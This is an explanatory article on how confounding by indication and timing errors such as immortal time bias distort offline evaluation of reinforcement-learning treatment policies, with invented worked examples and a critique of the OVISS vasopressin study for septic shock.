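# Confounding by indication in the offline evaluation of AI policies

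## Confounding by indication and why it misleads offline evaluation

Confounding by indication is a bias that arises when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who die more often, so hospital records can show more deaths among treated patients even when the treatment saves lives. Someone who takes those records at face value will conclude that the treatment does harm and that a rule for withholding it would be an improvement. In the scoping review *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, 38 of the 117 articles mention confounding by indication, more than mention any other specific type of bias.

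Machine learning has the same problem. Researchers use reinforcement learning, a family of methods that search for the decisions with the highest long-run reward, to derive treatment rules from hospital records. For example, the much-cited AI Clinician recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such a rule is called a policy, and it picks an action based on the facts about a patient. Because researchers don't want to try an unproven policy on intensive-care patients, they estimate from old records how it would have performed, which they call off-policy evaluation. The logging policy is the rule, human or machine, that made the decisions in the records, and the evaluated policy is the new rule being assessed.

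A logging policy can choose actions based on information that is missing from the log. Zhao (2026) observes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the record captures only in part. Clinicians look at patients and talk to them, but little of what they learn is coded. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point to bail hearings, venture capital and technology firms' automated systems as other settings where decisions depend on unlogged features. Logs of language model use may have the same problem, since people may take their harder questions to the stronger model.

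### What the term covers

Epidemiologists have never fully agreed on what "confounding by indication" means. Salas, Hofman and Stricker (1999), in *Confounding by indication*, identified three situations to which researchers had applied the term, or might have. The first is protopathic bias, where a drug taken for the early symptoms of an undiagnosed disease later seems to have caused the disease. The second is a form of selection bias, which comes from the way patients enter a study. The third is confounding by severity, where everyone has the disease but the worse cases get more treatment. Salas and colleagues proposed keeping "confounding by indication" for cases in which the disease itself is the confounder, regardless of its severity, and using "confounding by severity" for cases in which the severity is the confounder.

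The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) gives an example of the strict sense. Doctors prescribe aspirin to people with heart disease, who have more strokes, so aspirin users have more strokes even if aspirin has no effect on strokes. In data from an intensive care unit, the patients usually all have sepsis but differ in how severe it is. Under Salas and colleagues' rule, this is confounding by severity.

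Their proposal did not settle the matter. A more recent paper on drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, groups indication, contraindication and severity under one name. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, likewise cites Salas and colleagues for the general phenomenon while studying a stroke registry in which the distortion comes from severity. The broad sense is the useful one for offline evaluation. The estimate goes wrong because something affected both the decision and the outcome, and the arithmetic is the same whether it was a diagnosis or the severity of the illness.

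Confounding by contraindication makes a treatment look better than it is, the opposite of confounding by indication. A contraindication is a reason to withhold a treatment. For example, doctors avoid giving aspirin to patients who have had a stomach bleed, since aspirin can cause bleeding. Those patients go on to bleed more often than others even without aspirin, so the drug looks safer than it is. One set of records can easily contain both kinds of confounding, because doctors may treat harder as patients get sicker, until they judge a patient too frail for the treatment. An auditor who does not know how the decisions were made therefore cannot assume the direction of the error. Routine data often do not help. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a reporting guideline for drug studies, warns that billing records may hold little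 or nothing on the indication, the contraindications or the severity of disease, and that clinical records may have them buried in free text.

### Potential outcomes and the value of a policy

Explaining exactly what goes wrong requires notation for outcomes that did not happen. Each patient has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with treatment and $Y(0)$ without it, where 1 means death and 0 means survival. The treatment has an effect on a patient when the two differ. In Hernán and Robins's example, Zeus receives a heart transplant and dies within five days, but would have lived without it, so $Y(1)=1$ and $Y(0)=0$. The data show only the outcome under the action $A$ that the patient received, so $Y = Y(A)$.

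The value of a policy is the average outcome if that policy chose the action for everyone. For the policy "treat all" it is $E[Y(1)]$, the death rate if every patient in the population received treatment. What the records contain is $E[Y \mid A=1]$, the death rate among the patients whom the doctors chose to treat. A coin flip would make these two numbers equal, apart from chance, because it would produce treated and untreated groups with the same mix of potential outcomes. Doctors do not flip coins. The fallback is to assume that their choices were as good as random among patients who look the same in the record:

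$$Y(a) \perp A \mid X \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $X$ is everything recorded about the patient before the decision, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". The condition fails if an unrecorded factor, called a hidden confounder, affects both the decision and the outcome.

### Importance weighting and fitted Q-evaluation

Two estimators do most of the work in off-policy evaluation. Importance weighting starts from the propensity, $\pi_b(a \mid x)$, the probability that the logging policy takes action $a$ in situation $x$. (The letter b comes from "behaviour policy", the usual name for the logging policy in reinforcement learning.) With $\pi_e$ for the evaluated policy and $N$ patients, the estimate is

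$$\hat V(\pi_e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i Y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_e(A_i \mid X_i)}{\pi_b(A_i \mid X_i)}$$

If one in five similar patients received treatment, a treated patient has a propensity of 0.2. If the evaluated policy always treats, that patient gets a weight of 5 and also represents the four similar patients who went untreated. Patients whose treatment the evaluated policy would never have chosen get a weight of zero. For a sequence of decisions, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, multiply the weights from all the steps. The method needs overlap, meaning that the logging policy must sometimes take every action that the evaluated policy would take. Otherwise, there are no patients to reweight for the missing actions.

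Fitted Q-evaluation avoids propensities and uses regression. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it for records that each hold a situation $x_i$, an action $a_i$, an immediate cost $c_i$ and the next situation $x_i'$. The aim is a function $Q(x,a)$ that gives the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and following the evaluated policy from then on. The procedure starts from an arbitrary guess $Q_0$ and repeats two steps. It builds a target for every record,

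$$y_i = c_i + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}\big(x_i', \pi_e(x_i')\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. Then it fits a new function to these targets by least squares:

$$Q_k = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

Each round carries information about outcomes back one more decision. After $K$ rounds, the estimated value is the average of $Q_K(x, \pi_e(x))$ over the starting situations. With a single decision there is no next situation, so the procedure is one regression of the outcome on the situation and the action.

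Le and colleagues describe the usual trade-off between importance weighting, which is unbiased but often very noisy, and regression-based methods, which are steadier but can be biased if the regression model is wrong. Doubly robust methods combine the two. Importance weighting is unbiased only if $X$ contains every common cause of the decision and the outcome. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) sorts the existing estimators into the same three families and notes that none can handle unmeasured confounding.

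### A thousand patients

An invented example shows how badly confounding by indication can mislead. Of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Treatment cuts the risk of death by ten percentage points in both groups, from 50% to 40% in severe patients and from 20% to 10% in mild patients. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
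|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| All treated | 500 | 170 | 34% |
| All untreated | 500 | 130 | 26% |

If severity is missing from the record, an analyst sees only the last two rows. Of the treated patients, 34% died, compared with 26% of the untreated. Half of all patients received treatment, so the propensity appears to be 0.5 for everyone. To score "treat all", importance weighting gives each treated patient a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each untreated patient a weight of zero, so the estimated death rate is 2 × 170 / 1,000 = 34%. For "treat none", the weights are reversed and the estimate is 2 × 130 / 1,000 = 26%. For the doctors' own policy, every patient has a weight of 1 and the estimate is 300 / 1,000 = 30%.

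The true values follow from the risks in the example. If everyone received treatment, half the patients would have a 40% risk of death and half a 10% risk, for an average of 25%. If nobody did, the risks would be 50% and 20%, for an average of 35%.

| Policy | Estimate without severity | Estimate with severity | True death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all | 34% | 25% | 25% |
| The doctors' policy | 30% | 30% | 30% |
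| Treat none | 26% | 35% | 35% |

The ranking in the first column is the reverse of the true one. A hospital that switched to "treat none" based on that column would expect 40 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients but would have 50 more.

Including severity in the data removes the problem. The propensity of treatment is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones, so each of the 160 deaths among treated severe patients gets a weight of 1.25, and each of the 10 deaths among treated mild patients gets a weight of 5. The weighted total is 200 + 50 = 250 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 25%.

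Adding a second estimator does not protect against this bias. Without severity, fitted Q-evaluation regresses death on treatment alone, predicts 34% for the treated, and scores "treat all" at 34%. A doubly robust estimator takes that 34% and adds a correction for the regression's weighted errors, which average zero. All three methods therefore give 34%, which is nine points off. Zhao's advice to treat agreement between estimators as a diagnostic, and not as a reason to ignore the assumptions they share, applies here. The evaluation also reproduces the true 30% death rate under the doctors' policy, but this does not validate its estimate for "treat all". Scoring the logging policy on its own data requires no guess about what would have happened otherwise, so that figure is correct under any amount of confounding.

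If the doctors had instead treated 20% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones, this would be confounding by contraindication. Then 16% of treated patients and 44% of untreated patients would die, so a treatment that lowers mortality by ten percentage points would seem to lower it by 28.

The 34% is the right estimate of how likely a patient is to die, given that a doctor has decided to treat them, and a hospital could use it to predict demand for beds. But a policy evaluation has to estimate what would happen if the hospital treated everyone, and the 34% is the wrong figure for that.

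Gottesman and colleagues got a "treat none" kind of policy from real data. They applied a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ-failure scores. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The researchers explain that the data included no very sick patients who had gone without treatment, so the algorithm extrapolated optimistically about how such patients would do. That is a failure of overlap, and the case is not a clean instance of hidden confounding because the researchers had the organ-failure score. But severe illness had led to both the treatment and the deaths, and the policies recommended what the 1,000-patient example would predict.

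### When treatment changes the next decision

Sepsis care, like most care, involves a series of decisions. Today's treatment changes how ill the patient is tomorrow, which determines the next treatment. Because severity is both a result of earlier treatment and a cause of later treatment, ordinary adjustment for it fails even when the records contain it.

Suppose the example now covers two days. On the first day, the 1,000 patients are alike and a coin flip decides who gets treatment. By the second day, 40% of the treated patients and 60% of the untreated patients have become severely ill. Doctors then treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and the four risks of death are the same as before. The goal is to compare treating on both days with never treating.

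| Method | Treat on both days | Never treat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True death rates | 22% | 38% | −16 points |
| Ignore second-day severity | 31.8% | 28.2% | +3.6 points |
| Compare within severity groups, then average | 25% | 35% | −10 points |
| Importance weighting with severity | 22% | 38% | −16 points |

Ignoring severity makes the treatment look harmful, as it did with one decision. Comparing patients of the same severity on the second day gets the sign right but underestimates the benefit by six points, because the first day's treatment worked partly by keeping patients out of the severe group, and a comparison within groups leaves out that effect. In real data, patients who become severely ill despite treatment are probably also worse off in other ways than those who become severely ill without it, so even patients in the same group are not quite alike.

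Importance weighting works because it adjusts for each decision at the time it was made, without holding later severity fixed. A patient who was treated on both days and was severe on the second gets a weight of 1/0.5 for the coin flip times 1/0.8 for the second decision. Fitted Q-evaluation also gives 22%. It first predicts deaths from second-day severity and treatment, then averages those predictions over the severity that results from first-day treatment.

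The best-known real case concerns zidovudine, an early HIV drug. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, followed 2,178 HIV-positive men, of whom 1,296 started the drug and 750 died. The men's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, predicted who would start zidovudine and who would die, and zidovudine in turn affected later CD4 counts. In the raw data, men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of men off it. Adjusting for CD4 count and other characteristics at the start of follow-up lowered the ratio to 2.3, which would still make the drug look harmful. When Hernán and colleagues weighted each man by the inverse of the probability of his treatment history, given his changing CD4 count and other measurements, the ratio fell to 0.7, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.0.

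That last figure is far more believable than the first two, but the same data cannot confirm it. It rests on the assumption, which Hernán and colleagues call untestable, that CD4 count and six other regularly updated measures capture everything that influenced both the prescription and the risk of death.

### Sequential ignorability

The assumption has a name in the setting of repeated decisions: sequential ignorability. In words, there is no hidden confounder at any step. Among patients with the same recorded history up to a given moment, the next action has nothing to do with how those patients would fare under any course of treatment. In symbols, let $H_t$ be the recorded history up to decision $t$, including earlier actions, and let $Y(a_1,\dots,a_T)$ be the outcome that would follow the sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$. Then

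$$Y(a_1,\dots,a_T) \perp A_t \mid H_t \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and every sequence } a_1,\dots,a_T$$

Namkoong and colleagues state it slightly more fully, with all the later states and rewards in place of the single outcome $Y$. If the condition holds for the logging policy, and there is overlap, then the data determine the value of the evaluated policy:

$$V(\pi_e) = E\left[\,Y \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(A_t \mid H_t)}{\pi_b(A_t \mid H_t)}\right]$$

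The evaluated policy has to meet the condition too, and it usually does, because a program that reads only the record cannot act on anything outside it. The logging policy meets the condition if someone randomised the decisions, or if a machine made them using only inputs that it also logged. Namkoong and colleagues think the condition almost always fails when people make the decisions. In one of their examples, which came from an emergency physician, a patient's undiagnosed heart failure can delay the recognition of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, while also making death more likely. The record will show the late antibiotics but not the heart failure.

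A confounder can also be recorded but missing from the analysis. Reinforcement learning programs usually work with a summary of a patient's history, called the state, and the estimate cannot adjust for information the state leaves out. Gottesman and colleagues summarised sepsis patients by sorting their current measurements into 100 clusters. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the algorithm's recommended treatments agreed with those of the first run only 26% of the time. This instability does not measure confounding, but it shows how heavily recommendations can depend on a step that may seem routine.

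Small violations compound over many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues construct a case in which the actions have no effect. A hidden coin flip determines whether the patient does well and also slightly influences every decision. Suppose patients with a good flip get treatment with probability 55% at each step, and patients with a bad flip with probability 45%. Half of all patients do well under any policy. After one decision, importance weighting estimates that 55% would do well under "always treat", which is a modest error. After ten decisions, patients with a good flip outnumber those with a bad flip by about 7.4 to 1 among patients who were treated every time, and the estimate is 88%. These odds grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a worst case in one respect, because the same hidden factor pushes every decision in the same direction, but a doctor's private impression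 that a patient is doing badly could well do the same throughout a hospital stay.

### Why more data do not remove the bias

Statisticians distinguish estimation problems, which come from having too few cases and can be solved by adding more, from identification problems, which remain even with infinitely many cases because the recorded data do not determine the quantity of interest. Hidden confounding is an identification problem. Namkoong and colleagues point out that in the coin-flip example, the evaluation selects the wrong policy "even in the limit of infinite observations".

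Suppose that at a second hospital all patients are equally ill, doctors choose whom to treat at random, and the treatment raises the risk of death from 26% to 34%. Without a column for severity, this hospital's log has the same form and proportions as the log of the first hospital's 1,000 patients. Half the patients received treatment, 34% of those died, and 26% of the others died. Any method that uses only the log must return the same answer for both hospitals. But the right answer is to treat everyone at the first hospital and no one at the second, so the method is wrong for at least one of them. Adding a million patients from each hospital would not make the two logs any easier to tell apart.

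A larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain. With 100 patients, 50 of them treated, the usual 95% interval around the treated death rate of 34% runs from about 21% to 47%, which includes the true value of 25% for "treat all". With 1,000 patients, it runs from 30% to 38% and excludes the true value. With 100,000, it runs from 33.6% to 34.4%. Hernán and Robins point out that such intervals reflect only random error, so the stated 95% confidence becomes overconfidence as the population grows. They report that some statisticians prefer the term "compatibility interval", which implies less certainty.

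Large logs do help with distribution mismatch, the difference between the logged decisions and those the evaluated policy would make. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats this as a separate problem from confounding. More records can supply more examples of unusual decisions, and cautious algorithms can avoid actions with little data behind them. Neither addresses confounding, which arises from the reasons for the decisions. Zhao says that two popular cautious methods, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, "cannot repair unidentified causal effects".

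In the example, one more column would have removed the confounding, but a million more rows would not. Gottesman and colleagues stress that a real dataset's own statistics cannot show whether such a column is missing. Someone who knows how the doctors made their decisions has to say what information they used.

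## Writing the claim down as a trial

The claim "this policy would lower mortality" does not specify which patients it covers, what the policy is compared with, or when to start counting deaths. Epidemiologists make such a claim precise by describing the randomised trial that would test it, called the target trial. They then analyse the records to imitate each part of that trial. Hernán and Robins set out this method, target trial emulation, in a 2016 article on using big data when no randomised trial is available.

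The method mainly prevents timing mistakes, which can distort results more than confounding does. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* (Fu, 2023) gives an example from kidney medicine. The randomised IDEAL trial compared early with late dialysis and found a hazard ratio of 1.04, where 1 means equal rates. An emulation based on patient records gave 0.96. Two common designs that started follow-up before or after patients were assigned to a strategy gave 1.46 and 1.58, which would make early dialysis look dangerous.

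### What TARGET asks for

*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, appeared in JAMA and The BMJ in September 2025. It presents TARGET, a 21-item checklist for reporting such studies. Under the checklist, researchers should specify each part of the trial they would have liked to run, alongside how they reproduced it with their data. They should also state and justify their assumptions, including that of no unmeasured confounding. They should report how many people were eligible and how many fell under each strategy, give absolute as well as relative effects, and show how the results change under other reasonable choices.

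The TARGET checklist discourages phrases such as "emulated trial", because readers could mistake the study for a real trial. Vart (2026) argues in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that even "emulation" overstates the likeness, because records cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. A study can report all 21 items and still be wrong, so TARGET is not a quality score, but full reporting gives readers a much better chance of finding the errors.

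### The parts of the protocol

The eligibility criteria define the patients to whom the answer applies, and they can use only information available when a patient enters. A study therefore cannot drop patients because a blood test that the AI needs never came back, if the test was due after entry. Reep, Wils and Heunks (2025), in *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care*, add that a real trial would enrol only patients for whom either option is reasonable. The criteria should usually also exclude patients already on the treatment, since they have survived and tolerated it so far. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe a comparison of current users of hormone therapy with non-users, which suggested that the therapy protected against heart disease. A trial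 later found the opposite, and so did a reanalysis of the same records that compared women who started the therapy with women who did not.

The protocol must next describe the treatment strategies in enough detail for someone else to carry them out. For the AI policy, it must specify the version of the model, its inputs, how often it makes a recommendation, how soon staff must act, when they may overrule it, and what happens after treatment starts. It must describe the other arm in the same detail. That arm could be usual care, meaning whatever the doctors in the log did, or a simple rule that a hospital could adopt without any AI.

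The target trial assigns patients to strategies at random. Nobody in the records was told to follow the AI policy, so analysts can at best find doctors who happened to do what it would have recommended. Analysts assign each patient to the strategy that the patient's data fit, and adjust for differences between the groups. At the start of follow-up, most patients' data fit both strategies.

Time zero is the moment at which eligibility, assignment to a strategy and follow-up all begin. Randomisation aligns these automatically, but an analyst working from records has to align them. For questions about when to treat, Reep and colleagues say that time zero must be the first moment a patient becomes eligible. AI policies allow one other defensible choice, the hour when the model would first have recommended treatment. The analyst can find that hour for treated and untreated patients alike by running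 the model over every record. This choice narrows the question to patients whom the policy would treat now. An analyst who starts the clock at the first dose for treated patients and at admission for everyone else cannot answer any useful question.

Follow-up then runs to a fixed date or event under the same rules in both arms. The outcome should matter to patients and be equally easy to detect in both arms. Fu points out that sicker patients get more tests, so doctors find more problems in them. An AI policy's training reward can serve as an outcome, but deaths are easier to interpret.

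The causal contrast is the effect a study is meant to estimate. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a strategy, whether or not anyone follows it, and the per-protocol effect is the effect of following it. For an AI policy the difference is large. Doctors at a hospital that installs the model will see its advice and sometimes ignore it. A log made before the model existed contains no information about how often they would do so, so it can at best support an estimate for a policy that everyone follows.

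The analysis plan comes last and covers how to adjust for confounders, handle missing data and check the assumptions. If the same records were used to train the policy, the plan also has to set aside other records for the evaluation.

### Immortal time bias

Immortal time is a stretch of follow-up during which patients in one group cannot die, because of how the analyst formed the groups. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive in shock, and a policy is to start a certain drug within 12 hours. The drug has no effect. In the first 12 hours, 200 patients die before receiving it. At hour 12, doctors give the drug to 400 of the 800 survivors, chosen at random. Later, 100 of the treated survivors and 100 of the untreated survivors die.

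An analyst who sorts the finished records by whether each patient got the drug will count 100 deaths among 400 treated patients (25%) and 300 among 600 untreated patients (50%). The drug has no effect, but it appears to halve mortality because patients had to live for 12 hours to count as treated, which put all 200 early deaths in the untreated group. A coin decided who got the drug, so this bias is not confounding.

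The error can go in the opposite direction when a policy recommends waiting. Patients who die early never deviated from the policy, so an analyst who groups patients by whether their care matched it will count all of those deaths against the policy.

The effect can be just as large in real data. Hansford and colleagues cite a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, an apparent 44% reduction in the death rate. Using the same data to emulate the design of an actual trial gave a hazard ratio of 1.12 (interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with that trial's result.

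### Cloning, censoring and weighting

The clone-censor-weight method removes immortal time without requiring guesses about what the doctors intended. To show all three steps, the example needs doctors who choose which patients to treat. Suppose that 400 of the 800 survivors at hour 12 are severely ill, with a 40% risk of dying later, and 400 are mildly ill, with a 10% risk. Doctors give the drug to 300 of the severe patients and 100 of the mild ones. The drug still has no effect, so 400 of the 1,000 patients die whatever the doctors do: 200 before hour 12, then 160 severe and 40 mild patients.

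The analyst first clones every patient, putting one copy in the "start by hour 12" arm and the other in the "do not start" arm. Both arms now contain the same 1,000 people and the same 200 early deaths, because a patient who died at hour five had not yet broken either rule.

Each copy then stays in its arm as long as the patient's real treatment fits the strategy. When it no longer fits, the analyst censors the copy, ending its follow-up. At hour 12, the 400 survivors who did not get the drug leave the "start" arm, and the 400 who got it leave the other arm.

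The copies that remain differ from those that left, so the last step is to weight them. The "start" arm has kept 75% of its severe copies and 25% of its mild ones, so each severe copy gets a weight of 1/0.75 and each mild copy 1/0.25. The 120 later deaths among severe copies then count as 160, and the 10 among mild copies count as 40. Adding the 200 early deaths gives 400 per 1,000, which is correct. The same arithmetic gives 400 in the other arm.

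| Analysis | Start by hour 12 | Do not start | Apparent effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| True death rates | 40% | 40% | None |
| Sort by treatment received | 32.5% | 45% | −12.5 points |
| Clone and censor, severity not recorded | 46% | 34% | +12 points |
| Clone, censor and weight by severity | 40% | 40% | None |

If severity is missing from the records, cloning still counts the early deaths correctly, but every remaining copy gets the same weight of 2. The useless drug then appears to raise mortality from 34% to 46% because of confounding by indication. In this example, the timing error and the confounding bias the estimate in opposite directions, so correcting only the timing leaves the estimate about as wrong as before.

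A real AI policy makes many decisions per patient, and a patient's copy in the AI arm leaves the first time the doctor's action differs from the recommendation. The copies that remain get the ordinary importance weight, with a numerator of 1 at every decision because the policy always recommends one action. Cloning therefore needs the same assumption as importance weighting, sequential ignorability. No copy leaves a usual-care arm, because whatever the doctors did was usual care, so only the AI arm needs this weighting.

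### Grace periods

Doctors rarely act in the exact hour a model would choose. A grace period is a window after the recommendation in which starting treatment still counts as following the strategy. In the example, "start by hour 12" has a 12-hour grace period. Copies stay in the arm during the window whether or not treatment has begun, and the analyst censors those still untreated when the window closes.

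The same method can compare many rules at once. *Vergleich der Effektivität von multiplen dynamischen Behandlungsstrategien unter Nutzung der Target-Trial-Emulierung* (Kuehne, Hallsson and colleagues, 2023) compares rules for starting HIV drugs when the CD4 count first falls below some threshold between 200 and 500. Every patient begins with a copy under each rule. A patient who starts the drugs as soon as the count drops to 489 then fits only the rule with a threshold of 500. With a one-month grace period, a patient whose count has just fallen below a threshold can wait up to a month to start the drugs and still keep the copy under that rule.

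A longer window keeps more patients in the arm, but it also changes the policy under evaluation. "Start within six hours of the recommendation" includes whatever delays doctors chose within those six hours, so a policy that works through prompt treatment may look worse with the longer window.

### The OVISS study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of this framework because its result was striking and it appeared in a leading journal. The study included 14,453 adults with septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. All were receiving norepinephrine, the usual first drug for raising blood pressure. The question was whether and when to add a second drug, vasopressin.

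The researchers divided each stay into hours and trained a reinforcement learning model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They applied the resulting rule to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin when patients had less organ failure and were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 when doctors started it.

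Two analyses favoured the rule. Weighted importance sampling estimated a higher average reward for the rule than for the doctors. The main result came from a pooled logistic regression, which treats each hour of each patient's stay as a separate observation. It compared the odds of death when the doctor's action matched the rule's with the odds when it did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

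To adjust for confounding, the researchers weighted observations by the inverse of the probability of treatment and included baseline and hourly measurements. The baseline measurements were age, sex, body size, race and ethnicity, other illnesses, organ failure, blood pressure, lactate (a marker of poor circulation), norepinephrine dose, fluids, ventilation and dialysis. The hourly ones were vital signs, laboratory results and organ support.

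Kalimouttou and colleagues published their article six months before TARGET came out and followed TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models. The article does not set out a target trial, but readers can piece much of one together from it.

| Part | What OVISS specified | What a target trial would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults on norepinephrine in a first episode of septic shock | Evidence that every database can identify such patients |
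| Strategies | Start vasopressin in the hour the rule recommends it | A dose, a stopping rule and a grace period |
| Assignment | Agreement with the rule, judged hour by hour | Assignment to a whole strategy at time zero |
| Time zero | One hour after the onset of shock | Confirmation that norepinephrine had begun by then |
| Follow-up | Until 12 hours off norepinephrine, discharge from intensive care, or 120 hours | An end point that matches the outcome |
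| Outcome | Death in hospital | Nothing further |
| Causal contrast | Odds ratio for agreement against disagreement | Risk of death under the rule against usual care |
| Analysis | Weighted pooled logistic regression | A case that the list of confounders is complete |

Judging agreement hour by hour avoids the crudest immortal time bias, because it classifies a death in hour three by what happened up to then. The causal contrast is a bigger problem, because the odds ratio compares agreement with disagreement, and no hospital has a policy of disagreeing with the rule. Usual care is a mixture of both, so if agreement helps, switching from usual care to the rule should help less than the odds ratio suggests.

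The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients who received it at some point, but only 338 of them (14%) got it in the recommended hour. A grace period for starting the drug would have made more of the other 86% useful for evaluating a policy that a hospital could realistically follow.

The hourly blocks create a subtler timing problem. If a doctor starts a drug at ten past the hour, the average of that hour's blood pressures already reflects the drug. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined insulin infusions in intensive care. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell within the same block, grouping the data reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time. In simulated diabetes patients, fitted Q-evaluation on data grouped into two- or four-hour blocks predicted returns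 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Those figures do not apply directly to OVISS, which used shorter blocks and studied a different disease. But OVISS did average measurements within each hour, and its mortality result lost statistical significance when the researchers switched to two-hour blocks.

### Criticism of OVISS

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) raise the most detailed objections in *ABC'S of AI*, which uses OVISS to teach clinicians how to read AI studies. They note that the data lacked the choice of antibiotics, bacterial culture results, the use of other blood-pressure drugs, and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection, for example by draining an abscess. They doubt that two of the validation databases can reliably identify septic shock by the study's criteria. They also consider the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison too weak. One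 rule added vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose rose above 0.7, well above the dose at which most doctors in the study had already added it. Murray and colleagues would have tried a threshold of 0.25.

*OVISS*, a review on the critical care website The Bottom Line, adds that doctors base this decision partly on heart ultrasound, the response to fluids and how quickly colour returns to pressed skin, none of which were inputs to the model. Its author, Hrishee Vaidya, also asks how many extreme weights the researchers had to cap and how accurately they had modelled the doctors' decisions. Vaidya also co-wrote the study of time blocks, so the two critiques are not independent.

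Others were more positive. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a comment from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, calls OVISS "outstanding and well-designed". In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah denies that OVISS shows reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians, but accepts its evidence that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes. The conclusion about earlier vasopressin depends on controlling confounding just as much as the one about reinforcement learning.

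Kalimouttou and colleagues had conceded much of this in the original article. They list the source of infection and the timing of its control among the unmeasured variables, and call for randomised trials before bedside use. They also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring. If so, the patients who got it early may have done better because of the monitoring.

*When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) summarises a study by Sacha and colleagues that used two of the same databases but reached a different conclusion about timing. Among 1,409 patients, time since the onset of shock was not significantly associated with death after adjustment for norepinephrine dose and lactate at the start of vasopressin. This does not refute OVISS, because if waiting causes the norepinephrine dose to rise, adjusting for that dose hides part of the harm of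 waiting. A written protocol for each study would at least have made it clear that they addressed different questions.

Rewriting OVISS as a target trial would fix the vague comparison, the missing grace period, and the mismatch between follow-up and outcome. But it would not show when a surgeon drained an abscess. Fu states that emulation does not solve confounding, and that researchers must still measure the confounders and adjust for them properly.

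### The randomised vasopressin trials

Two large trials had already tested vasopressin in septic shock, and neither found that it saved lives overall. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes one of them, VASST, which randomised 778 patients to norepinephrine with or without low-dose vasopressin. Among the less severely ill, 26.5% of the vasopressin group died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of the norepinephrine-only group. This fits the OVISS rule, which favours early treatment, but it is a subgroup result, and Kalimouttou and colleagues report only weak evidence that the effect differed by severity (P = 0.10).

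VANISH comes closer to the rule's timing. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that its patients started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, slightly below the rule's 0.20. *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data* reports that, among the trial's 408 patients, 30.9% of the vasopressin group and 27.5% of the norepinephrine group had died after 28 days. Mortality was therefore 3.4 points higher in the vasopressin group, with an interval from 5.4 points lower to 12.3 points higher.

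These trials do not rule out the OVISS estimate. An odds ratio of 0.81 applied to VANISH's 27.5% would lower the death rate by about four points, which is inside that interval. Murray and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which the relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). In the OVISS validation hospitals, where about 41% of patients died, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88, close to the most favourable end of that interval. The OVISS estimate is therefore possible but optimistic, and none of these trials tested the rule itself.

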